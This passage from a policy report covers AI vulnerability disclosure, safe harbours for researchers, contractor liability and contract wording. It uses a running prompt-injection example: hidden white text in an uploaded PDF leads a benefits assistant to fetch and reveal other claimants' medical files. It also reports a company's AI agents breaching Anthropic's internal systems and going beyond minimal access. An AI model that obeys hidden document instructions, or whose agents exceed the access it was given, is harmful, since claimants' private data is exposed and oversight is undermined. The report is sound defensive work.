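Disclosure platforms later made similar terms available to many more companies. In January 2026, HackerOne announced a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if others pursue them over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so if the benefits agency adopted it, the rented model would still not be covered.

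Companies' safe harbours also differ in who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne says the organisation should not decide alone and cannot withdraw protection afterwards. GitHub reserves the "sole right" to decide. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM", whereas the Justice Department's definition mentions only individuals and the public. A company with wording like IBM's could argue that an embarrassing publication harmed it.

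Many suppliers offer much less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36 percent had no channel for reports and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection was in scope 71 percent of the time and jailbreaking 27 percent. Companies that build applications with generative AI, as the prime contractor does, typically accepted reports but did not mention AI in their policies. A researcher reading such a policy could not tell whether it permitted the white-text test.

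### Protection by statute in Belgium, Portugal and the UK

Some countries protect researchers by law, even where a system's owner has made no promise. Belgium has done so since February 2023, and its current rules are in its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024. Researchers must have no intent to defraud or cause harm, and must do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. They must send the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre a short notice within 24 hours of finding the flaw and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish the flaw without the centre's consent.

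Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025. Researchers must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and must not seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. They may not use methods such as phishing, installing malware or overloading a service. They must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair.

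For the white-text test, the agency's and contractor's consent would matter less under either law. Each law gives the researcher steps to follow, and a national body learns of the flaw even if the owner ignores it. But these laws protect people from prosecution in their own country. They do not oblige an American model developer to keep a researcher's account open, and they would not decide a lawsuit in a US court.

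In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act has no defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. A British agency can help protect researchers through its contracts, because access is authorised under the Act if a person entitled to control it has consented.

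### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Such rules can be hard to apply even when a company has invited testing, as an argument in October 2026 showed. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), sells AI security tools to government and business. It ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty and found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours.

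Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reported Cathedral's account that its agents got in by exploiting flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Washington Post*, the agents reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and staff messages about advanced models.

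Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers had spent days failing to break into its own software before turning to outside products. They had reached some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model weights or AI system code. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules, not accurately disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and accessed as little data as possible.

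Cathedral can argue that the data belonged to Anthropic, which had invited people to look for ways in. Anthropic can argue that it had no power to permit attacks on another company's product. The benefits agency would face the same dispute over scope if a researcher reached claimants' files through a flaw in the cloud provider's support software.

"Minimum" access is also open to interpretation. One salary record would show that the path worked, but not that it also led to staff messages. A tester hired to find out how far an attacker could get would keep going, whereas most disclosure policies require researchers to stop once they have confirmed a flaw. A policy could specify in advance how many records a researcher may open and whether they may move from one system to the next.

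Cathedral also had a commercial reason to publicise the intrusion, since it sells protection against such attacks. That motive does not clearly rule out good faith under the Justice Department's definition, which requires only that researchers use their findings "primarily" for security. Cathedral would find it harder to meet the Portuguese law's limit on financial gain.

Whoever is right about the rules, the research led Anthropic to close the path and disable the affected software until its makers confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, 凤凰网 reported.

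### Whether safe harbours shelter attackers

A safe harbour might give criminals an excuse. Someone caught copying claimants' files could say they were doing research, and the agency would have to disprove it.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which the company or a court could check afterwards. A thief who kept the files or never reported the flaw would not qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to show that they had met the conditions for protection, which include not taking sensitive information. Banning testing or leaving a system out of a VDP deters few criminals.

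These replies are convincing about lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the evidence, but less convincing about account suspensions. A security team that sees someone downloading medical records at 3 a.m. cannot wait to find out why. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. A promise never to block a researcher would have made that response harder. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour.

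The prime contractor should be free to block suspicious traffic immediately, but if the person turns out to have followed the rules, it should restore their account and take no legal action. A criminal could still steal files and then submit a report to gain protection if caught. Setting a short reporting deadline and checking the report against the server logs make this harder.

### Specimen wording for an authorisation clause

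An agency could adapt the following wording with its lawyers. Schedule A lists every supplier whose service the AI system depends on, and Schedule B lists those that refuse to allow testing.

| Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The Contractor authorises any person to test the System for security flaws, by hand or with automated tools, under the Agency's vulnerability disclosure policy. The System includes the website, the application, all connected tools and the services of suppliers in Schedule A that have consented. | The CFAA and the copyright exemption for security research both turn on authorisation. Naming the connected tools prevents an argument over whether the lookup tool is in scope. |
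| The Contractor will not sue, or ask anyone to prosecute, a person who made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It waives any terms of use, and any claim about access controls, that would prevent such testing. | This covers civil suits, terms of service and section 1201. The word "effort" protects a researcher who makes a small mistake. |
| The Contractor may block traffic to protect the service or personal data. It will restore a tester's account within five business days of learning that the tester acted in good faith. | The contractor can stop a possible attack before it knows who is responsible. |
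| Before award, the Contractor will ask each supplier in Schedule A for the same written promises and will list in Schedule B any that refuse. | The agency learns of refusals while it can still choose another bidder, and can tell researchers which services to avoid. |
| A tester who sees another person's data remains protected if they stop, report it to the Agency within 24 hours, show it to nobody else and delete it. | Researchers need not hide an accidental discovery, and claimants' data goes no further. |
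| If the Contractor disputes a tester's good faith, an independent reviewer named in the policy will decide. The Contractor may not withdraw permission for testing already done. | Neither the contractor nor the agency, which might both be embarrassed by a report, decides alone. |
| The Contractor will publish these promises, and any tester may enforce them. | The researcher has not signed the contract, and US courts rarely let outsiders enforce a government contract unless it clearly gives them that right. |

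The wording does not require the agency to pay a researcher's legal costs, because US law generally bars federal agencies from making open-ended financial commitments. It also does not stop a supplier in Schedule B from suing the researcher.

If the model developer is in Schedule B, the agency can still ask the prime contractor for a test copy of the assistant that runs an open-weight model on the contractor's own servers. Researchers could then attack the lookup tool without sending anything to the developer. The most dependable repair would be in that tool. The results would not show how well the developer's model resists hidden instructions.

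## Who is liable when a reported flaw is not fixed

A contractor that keeps billing a federal agency without fixing a reported flaw may owe the government three times the loss if the flaw breaches a security term. People whose data leaked receive none of that money. The liability falls mainly on the prime contractor, even where only the model developer can fix the flaw.

Suppose the benefits agency's contract says that claimants may see only their own files, and the agency pays the prime contractor $100,000 a month. On 1 March the researcher sends the contractor the white-text PDF. An engineer reproduces the leak, but a manager decides not to fix it. On 1 June a criminal uses the same method to copy 400 files.

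### How a report creates liability

The False Claims Act is a Civil War-era law against fraudulent contractors. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has used it since 2022 to penalise contractors for poor cybersecurity. The main provision, the U.S. Code's *False claims*, covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment or causes someone else to present one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud.

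Before 1 March, the contractor could say it believed its access controls worked, but the engineer's test ended that defence. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) that a defendant is judged by what it knew and believed, not by what a reasonable person might have thought. The contractor's invoices for March, April and May, which total $300,000, are therefore much riskier than February's.

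A known flaw makes an invoice false only if the flaw breaches a requirement and the breach is material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the Supreme Court called this test "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), and that labelling a term "material" does not satisfy it. In a later case the firm cites, a court found a breach immaterial because the government had known about it and kept buying.

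The contractor therefore has a good reason to tell the agency about the flaw, because it is harder to show that a breach is material if the agency knows about it and keeps paying. For the same reason, an agency that keeps the assistant running during a repair should state in writing that it still requires the fix.

If a court decided that the flaw halved the value of the assistant for three months, the government's loss would be $150,000. The contractor would owe three times that, $450,000, plus penalties. The court could reduce the $450,000 to $300,000, twice the loss, if the contractor disclosed everything it knew within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperated fully. The disclosure must come before any case begins and before the contractor knows of an investigation. It must also go to officials responsible for investigating false claims, so a notice to the agency's contracting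 officer may not be enough. A contractor that waits to disclose until a slow repair is finished could miss the 30-day deadline.

### Who revealed the breaches in recent settlements

Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle government allegations that it sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, knowingly failed to correct the design features that made it vulnerable, and falsely claimed to meet security standards (Justice Department, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). Of the recent cybersecurity settlements, this one comes closest to a case about an unfixed product flaw. A former Illumina director revealed the problem. The announcement does not mention an attack on the machines, so a contractor may have to pay even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

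LOGZONE, a logistics contractor for the Navy, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had billed the Navy without putting required security controls in place, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. An audit revealed the breach.

Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, disclosed its own breach. The company and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million over missing security controls and over sensitive files sent to an unauthorised software company in Egypt, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

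Employees or former employees also brought the cases against ILC, Honeywell Aerospace and Johnson Controls. In November 2026, ILC, an aerospace company, agreed to pay $13 million. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay just over $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Johnson Controls, which supplies building systems, agreed to pay $5 million, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026). No court found any of the six companies liable.

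None of these accounts credits an outside researcher's report. That is not very surprising, because most of the alleged breaches concerned internal networks and missing security plans, which outsiders can rarely see. But a researcher can demonstrate a flaw in a public AI assistant, and the email reporting it would show when the contractor learned of it.

Employees have a strong financial reason to use such an email, because anyone may sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the proceeds. In the Illumina, ILC, Honeywell and Johnson Controls cases, the whistleblowers received between 17 and 19 percent. If the benefits contractor paid $450,000, its engineer would receive $81,000 at an 18 percent share. But these suits face a constitutional challenge. An appeals court rejected one argument against them in September 2026 and sent others back to a lower court, according to Morgan Lewis'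 *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

Lawsuits are slow, so an agency that needs a flaw fixed quickly has to rely on its contract. A whistleblower's complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and courts can extend that period. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace, the whistleblower sued in March 2022, the alleged breach continued until the end of 2023, and the parties settled in August 2026.

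Selling the business does not necessarily end the liability. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing, which took over one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million over conduct that, according to the Justice Department, occurred before the sale. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the buyer became the "successor in liability". A company buying the benefits contractor should therefore ask to see its unresolved vulnerability reports.

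### Why a contractor may prefer not to invite reports

Fixing a reported flaw can leave a contractor worse off even when it would benefit everyone else. Suppose a repair costs $40,000 and there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker will find the flaw first. A leak would cost the contractor $200,000 and the agency and claimants a combined $1 million. The total expected loss from doing nothing is $120,000, three times the cost of the repair, but the contractor's share is only $20,000, half the cost of the repair.

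Once the contractor receives a report of the flaw, it must pay the $40,000 for the repair or risk a False Claims Act case. If it never receives one, it can avoid the expense and honestly say that it did not know. Its lawyers might therefore reasonably advise against publishing an address for reports, especially as no general federal rule requires it to publish one.

Avoiding reports of flaws does not always protect a contractor. A contractor that sets up a mailbox for reports and tells staff not to read it looks deliberately ignorant. One that promised to follow a disclosure standard is in breach if it has no mailbox at all. A contractor's own engineers may also find the flaw, in which case it knows about the flaw anyway.

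A contractor is safest if it accepts reports and fixes the flaws they describe. This is much easier with the lookup tool, which the prime contractor wrote, than with a rented model it cannot change. An agency that wants reports about both should make receiving them less burdensome for the contractor.

### Terms that change the incentive

An agency can give the contractor a period to fix a newly reported flaw without penalty. For example, under the contract, a flaw the contractor did not know about could become a breach only after 30 days, provided that the contractor tells the agency within 72 hours and applies any temporary protection the agency asks for. The agency cannot promise immunity under the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department enforces. But it can define what counts as a breach, and an invoice sent during the 30 days would then be less likely to be false.

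A penalty-free period leaves claimants exposed to the flaw while the contractor faces no penalty, and the contractor might use all 30 days for a repair that takes two. The agency should keep the right to switch off document uploads immediately, and should exclude from the penalty-free period any flaws that the contractor already knew about or caused by skipping a required test.

An agency could give a contractor credit for reporting a flaw itself by reducing any contractual damages or noting the prompt report in the contractor's performance review. The Justice Department does something similar. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it followed guidelines in its own manual when it credited Aero Turbine and its owner for disclosing the breach, cooperating and acting promptly. They still paid $1.75 million, and the announcement does not include how much the credit reduced the payment,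 so other contractors cannot tell from it what they would save by disclosing.

Credit for disclosing flaws can also reward careless work, because a contractor with more flaws has more to disclose. The agency should base credit on how quickly the contractor reports and repairs a flaw, never on the number of reports.

A separate remediation budget removes the contractor's main reason to avoid reports, the cost of acting on them. The benefits agency might set aside 5 percent of the $1.2 million annual contract price, or $60,000, and release money only after a repair passes a retest. That budget could pay for the $40,000 repair in the earlier example.

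An agency that budgets for repairs risks paying twice for a product that should have been secure when it was delivered. Bidders might also do less testing before delivery if they expect the agency to pay for repairs later. The budget should cover new kinds of attack and repairs beyond what the contract requires. If a lookup tool was delivered without a check on who was logged in, for example, the contractor should pay for the repair because the tool should have had that check from the start.

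Honeywell's settlement bars the company from charging government contracts for corrective work done in response to the government's audit or investigation. An agency could apply the same rule to its budget for fixing flaws, which would give contractors a reason to start repairs before an investigation begins.

The penalty-free period is probably the best of the three terms to start with. It costs the agency little, and the contractor gets it only by reporting the flaw. The budget makes more sense for large contracts, where the agency has staff who can judge whether the contract already covered a repair.

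### The gap between two contracts

A small prime contractor may make promises to an agency that its model developer has never made to the contractor. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March 2026 draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, but its only agreement with the provider was a set of standard terms it could not negotiate. Baker Botts points out that a whistleblower would sue the company holding the contract, even though another company controlled the technology.

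*The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) found much the same problem in GSA's June draft, which left prime contractors with risks they did not fully control. GSA later softened the flow-down clause to require only best efforts, but an agency that writes a stricter clause can recreate the problem.

The prime contractor may promise to fix serious security flaws within 30 days, but a developer's standard terms commonly offer the model as is, with no repair date, and cap the developer's liability at about a year's fees. If the contractor pays $60,000 a year for the model and a leak costs it $500,000, it might recover no more than $60,000 from the developer, even if the developer was at fault.

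Suppliers without a government contract can still be liable under the False Claims Act. Swiss Automation, which machines parts for defence contractors, agreed to pay over allegations that its poor protection of technical drawings had caused false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. But a model developer would be much harder to hold liable if it promised nothing about repairs and did not know what the prime contractor had promised. It could be liable if it signed a security statement it knew was false, which may be one reason large developers are reluctant to sign such statements for individual customers.

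### Who pays after the leak

After the criminal copies the 400 files on 1 June, the agency switches off the assistant for six weeks. If the contract says nothing more about liability, the costs would probably fall as follows.

| Cost | Who probably pays first | Chance of passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the lookup tool | Prime contractor | Low, because the contractor wrote the tool |
| Making the model more resistant to hidden instructions | Model developer, if it chooses to | No customer can insist on it |
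| Extra staff during the outage | Agency | Depends on whether the contract excludes indirect losses |
| The assistant's fee during the outage | Depends on the payment terms | Better if the fee depends on the assistant being available |
| Notifying the 400 claimants | Agency | Reasonable, if the contractor breached a security term |
| Harm to a claimant | The claimant | Poor, without proof of financial loss |

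Ten temporary staff at $1,500 a week would cost the agency $90,000 over the six weeks. The contractor might call this an indirect loss, which many commercial contracts exclude, so the agency should list replacement staff as a recoverable cost. The agency may still be able to claim this money after a False Claims Act settlement. In its settlement with Honeywell, for example, the government kept the right to pursue claims for defective services and consequential losses.

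The claimant is in the weakest position. The government and the whistleblower share the proceeds of a False Claims Act case, and the claimant gets nothing. The Privacy Act allows damages against a federal agency only for intentional or wilful violations, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court limited those damages to proven financial loss. A claimant whose neighbours learn of a psychiatric diagnosis may suffer badly but have no financial loss to prove.

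People whose data is exposed can also sue the contractor as a group, but the payments can be small. Johnson Controls agreed to a separate $5.475 million settlement with people whose information may have been exposed in a 2023 incident. The company notified about 578,699 people, who can claim an estimated $50 or up to $5,000 in documented losses (Levine, 2026, *Johnson Controls $5.475M Data Breach Settlement*). The fund would come to about $9.46 each if it were divided equally among everyone notified, so the $50 estimate depends on most people not claiming.

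An agency can do better by requiring the contractor to fund a fixed payment to each affected claimant, without proof of loss. At $500 each, the 400 claimants would receive $200,000. This would also give the contractor more reason to repair the flaw in March. Small firms would need insurance to make this promise, and the agency would probably pay part of the premium through a higher price.

### Whether contractors obey terms when they certify themselves

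US defence contracts have contained detailed security terms for years, but there is little reason to trust contractors to certify their own compliance. The clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect sensitive defence information using the controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171. A 2019 audit found many of these controls missing at nine contractors that had said they complied.

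The Defense Department responded with three levels of assessment, as Schoemaker describes. A contractor's self-assessment gives low confidence. Officials review the contractor's security plans and interview its staff for medium confidence, and check the controls on site for high confidence.

Scores from the lowest and highest levels of assessment can differ widely. LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), but government assessors scored it at −170 on a scale that runs down to −203. Its official score was therefore 280 points too high.

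ILC's case suggests that delay is not always due to technical difficulty. The government alleged breaches since 2018. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, told Starks it had brought the company into compliance by October 2024. If so, the new owner took about four months to deal with problems that had lasted about six years.

These cases show that a contractor can report full compliance for years while basic protections are missing. They do not show how many contractors break the rules, because nine companies are a small sample and settlements involve only companies that were caught or came forward.

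The Defense Department introduced third-party certification because it could not rely on contractors' own statements. Its first plan for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would have required most suppliers to pass an on-site check before they could win a contract. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the bureaucracy and the use of private auditors. Schoemaker reports that the Department then cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It began phasing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments, and scheduled the wider use of outside assessors for November 2026.

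Schoemaker recommends outside auditors for AI as well, but only for riskier systems, and the government would make the final decision. That seems right for the benefits assistant, which handles medical records. Before each renewal, the agency should also ask for evidence it can verify independently, such as a log showing that the lookup tool refused requests for another claimant's file. This would be much more informative than a signed statement that access controls are "adequate."

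### Specimen flow-down wording

An agency could adapt these terms with its lawyers. They apply to every supplier the system depends on, including a developer that never receives government data. If a developer refuses them, the contractor must protect the agency in another way, but does not have to vouch for a model it cannot inspect. The numbers in square brackets are starting points for negotiation.

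1. "Supplier" means any company whose model, software or hosting the System needs in order to work, whether or not that company handles the Agency's data.
2. The Contractor will include paragraphs 3 to 6 in its agreement with each Supplier, and will require the Supplier to obtain the same promises from any company on which its own product depends.
3. The Supplier will accept vulnerability reports from the Contractor, the Agency and the public. It will tell the Contractor within [72 hours] if it learns of a flaw that could expose the Agency's data.
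4. Within [10] business days of receiving a valid report, the Supplier will state in writing whether its product contributes to the flaw. If it does, the Supplier will give a date for the repair or explain why it cannot make one, and will describe any way to limit the harm.
5. The Supplier will give the Contractor enough information to test the repair, and will allow the Contractor to share that information with the Agency.
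6. If the Supplier misses its repair date without good reason, it will pay the Contractor's resulting costs up to [$250,000]. These include replacement services, notices to affected people and any fixed payments the Contractor owes them.
7. Before award, the Contractor will list every Supplier that has refused any of these terms. For each refusal, it will propose a safeguard that it controls, a different Supplier, or a way to switch off the affected feature. The Contractor is responsible for making that measure work.
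8. When the Contractor certifies the security of a Supplier's product, it will identify the Supplier's written statements and the tests on which it relies. It will correct the certification within [five] business days of learning that any part of it is wrong.

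## Receiving reports and fixing flaws in AI systems

Software companies have an established routine for handling vulnerability reports. AI models make almost every step harder, mainly because the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Agencies therefore need a numerical test for when a model flaw counts as fixed, and deadlines that depend on facts both sides can check.

CISA and its partners published a guide on disclosure programmes on 15 July 2026, which describes the usual process for software and online services. The guide is only advice, so an agency has to write the parts it wants into the contract.

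### Receiving the report

The guide suggests acknowledging a report within two or three business days. It also recommends keeping vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. For example, a call-centre worker might treat a message about the benefits assistant that begins "your chatbot showed me someone else's file" as an ordinary complaint, apologise and close it.

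A disclosure policy should also specify the minimum contents of a report, such as a summary or a working example of the attack. Longpre and others proposed a fuller report form for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Reporters give the system and its version, a session identifier, the time, the context, a description of the flaw and the policy the behaviour breaks. If the flaw has not yet harmed anyone, they can add material for repeating the test and statistical evidence that the behaviour recurs.

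The session identifier may be the most useful of these for the benefits assistant, because the prime contractor can use it to search its own logs for the model version, the uploaded text and the request to the lookup tool. The website should display the identifier.

### Reports written with AI

AI has made reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. In 2025 the share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent, and Stenberg largely blamed careless use of AI. If each report takes an hour to check, the checking time per genuine report rose from less than seven hours to more than 20.

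The strain of handling vulnerability reports falls most heavily on volunteers. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles reports for PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026), which funds the language's development, announced a grant for a team to improve security across PHP projects. daily.dev's *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* attributes the grant partly to pressure from AI-generated reports.

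But AI also finds real flaws. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of problems he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs. A more serious case involved several bugs that researchers found in PHP in 2024. The bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks from them.

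An agency that rejected every AI-assisted report would lose findings like Calif's, so it would do better to ask for evidence that is hard to fabricate. The benefits agency could put a random phrase in a fictitious claimant's medical record. A report that quotes the phrase proves that someone reached the record, and a script can check for the phrase in a second. Reports without the phrase should go into a slower queue, because a careful researcher may have noticed the flaw and stopped before opening any record.

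### Reproducing the flaw

Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team judges a report only after a member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. For most ordinary bugs, a few attempts show whether the problem can be reproduced.

An engineer who repeats the steps in a report may not reproduce the flaw in a language model, because the model's answers vary. Suppose a researcher's PDF makes an assistant leak a file once in 20 uploads on average. An engineer who tries it three times has an 86 percent chance of seeing no leak (0.95³ ≈ 0.86) and might close a valid report. The engineer would need 59 uploads to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one leak.

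The contractor should make at least 60 attempts before it calls a model flaw unreproducible. It should use the model version and settings from the original session, because the developer may have changed the model since. It should also record how often the attack worked, so that the success rate can be compared before and after the repair.

### Ranking reports by severity

Many organisations set repair deadlines by severity. The Defense Department's disclosure programme allows seven days for a critical flaw, 21 for a medium one and 60 for a low one, according to AFCEA's *Combating Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The programme ranks flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10.

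People often make those judgements differently. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) tested this on a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities. Three of the office's cybersecurity specialists divided the sample so that two of them independently scored each vulnerability. Of the 69 they completed, both specialists chose identical score components for only eight, or 12 percent. An AI model was about as inconsistent.

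In the version used in the test, the basic score has eight components. Two evaluators can disagree on one and still reach the same rank, so the figure does not mean that 88 percent of flaws would have got different deadlines. If evaluators agreed on each component 77 percent of the time, independently, they would match on all eight about 12 percent of the time. NIST also pointed out that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score, which the test did not reproduce.

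Still, a single disagreement over scoring can change a deadline. Suppose a contract allows 14 days to fix a high-severity flaw and 30 days to fix a medium one. One evaluator of the white-text attack decides that the claimant's account the attacker needs counts as a privilege, and scores the flaw 6.5, which is medium. Another reasons that anyone can open an account and scores it 7.5, which is high, so the contractor has 16 fewer days to fix it.

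The contractor would prefer the first reading. NIST officials worried that companies might bias scores for their own products, although the inspector general's office said the officials had provided no evidence of this. Companies may also know things about a flaw that outsiders don't, but a contract that attaches penalties to the score gives them more reason to bias it.

The agency can't count on the National Vulnerability Database to settle the dispute either. Its backlog grew from about 13,000 unprocessed vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer score every vulnerability.

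CISA and its partners recommend systems such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which an organization decides how quickly to act on a flaw by answering questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting it. They also tell suppliers not to assume that customers have put recommended protections in place. The prime contractor therefore should not rank the white-text attack lower on the grounds that the agency should have restricted uploads.

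It is simpler for a contract to tie the shortest deadline to three facts: whether the system showed someone another person's data, whether an attacker has used the flaw, and whether the details are public. Server logs can usually show the first two, and nobody has to calculate a score.

### Getting the report to whoever can fix it

The white-text report needs to go to both the prime contractor and the model developer, because each can fix part of the flaw. If the same weakness affects other products that use the model, their makers need a warning too.

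Longpre and others (2025) proposed shared infrastructure for reporting AI flaws, including a coordination centre that would send reports to the companies and other groups they affect. Researchers would not have to work out which developers had the same weakness. The centre would be most useful for attacks that transfer from one company's model to another's, since a developer that receives such a report has little commercial reason to alert its competitors.

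CISA already coordinates reports about flaws in conventional products. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, it checks each new report for duplicates, then works with the vendors to understand the flaw. Its online platform lets several companies prepare repairs and publish together. The White House launched another possible route, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, in July 2026. The clearinghouse has begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities from many industries, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

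Duplicate reports of model flaws are harder to recognise. Two PDFs with differently worded hidden text may exploit the same weakness, while one PDF may cause two products to leak files for unrelated reasons. Coordinators could group reports by the repair they need, which would separate a missing check in one contractor's lookup tool from a model's general tendency to follow hidden text.

The joint guide warns that an embargo, the period when the parties agree to keep a flaw secret, is more likely to fail when many parties share the report. It adds that a long embargo may not reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. A sensible compromise is to send the hostile PDF only to companies that need it to fix the flaw. Other users of the model can receive a warning that omits the text of the attack and includes a protective step, such as limiting document tools to the records of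 the person logged in.

### Repairing the flaw and others like it

The guide tells suppliers who fix a flaw to look for others of the same kind. The prime contractor should therefore examine more than the lookup tool. If the assistant can also change a claimant's bank details or send letters, the tools it uses to do so may lack the same check.

Senior managers should hear about types of flaw that recur. A contractor dealing with its fourth hidden-instruction attack in a year probably needs to redesign what the model is allowed to do.

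Suppliers should also share the repair with the researcher, who can test whether it works. This is especially useful for a model flaw, because the person who found one wording that exploits the flaw is well placed to find another. But the researcher may not want to work unpaid, so the agency still needs its own test. In the Defense Department's programme, an internal team checks every repair and keeps the report open until the repair is complete.

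### A working definition of "fixed"

A change to the lookup tool is fairly easy to check, because the tool either refuses a request for another claimant's file or it doesn't. Training the model to resist hidden instructions only makes a leak less likely, so the contract has to specify what likelihood of a leak is acceptable and how confident the agency must be that the model meets that limit.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency can choose *n* large enough that a system with *p* at the permitted limit would rarely pass.

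| Permitted success rate | Attempts needed, with no successes, for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For an assistant that handles medical records, a reasonable starting point is to require 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts cause a leak. A test of 3,000 attempts with no leaks would meet this standard, and would cost $150 at five cents an upload.

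An unrepaired system could pass a much smaller test. If the original attack worked once in 500 attempts, every attempt in a 300-attempt test would fail about 55 percent of the time.

The attempts also need to differ, because a filter that blocks only the researcher's exact phrase would stop the original PDF all 3,000 times. The test should use 3,000 different documents that vary in wording, language, file format and how they hide text. They should be written after the repair and kept from the contractor. An AI model can write most of them. The agency should also upload the original PDF 300 times.

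An attempt should count as a success for the attacker if the answer contains another claimant's data. With the new check in place, the model may still follow the hidden instruction and request the file, but the lookup tool blocks the request. The agency should record these requests, since they show how much depends on that one check.

A system that rejected every document would pass, so the agency should also confirm that ordinary uploads still work. The contractor must not repeat the test until it gets a good result. A system that leaks once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so it would have slightly better than even odds of passing at least once in 14 tries. After a failure, the contractor should change the system and be tested on new documents.

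Even a fair test covers only the kinds of attack in its sample, and a determined attacker will look for others. A low success rate may also be too high for a system that anyone can attack repeatedly. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, an attacker who uploads 1,000 malicious documents has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one leak. Where one leak would expose a person's records, an agency should treat a repair to the model alone as reducing the risk. It should call the flaw fixed only if ordinary code also prevents the leak when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

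This standard may be impossible to meet for some flaws. For example, no permission check will stop hidden text from making the assistant give a claimant the wrong appeal deadline. In that case, the agency has to rely on the numerical test or remove the feature.

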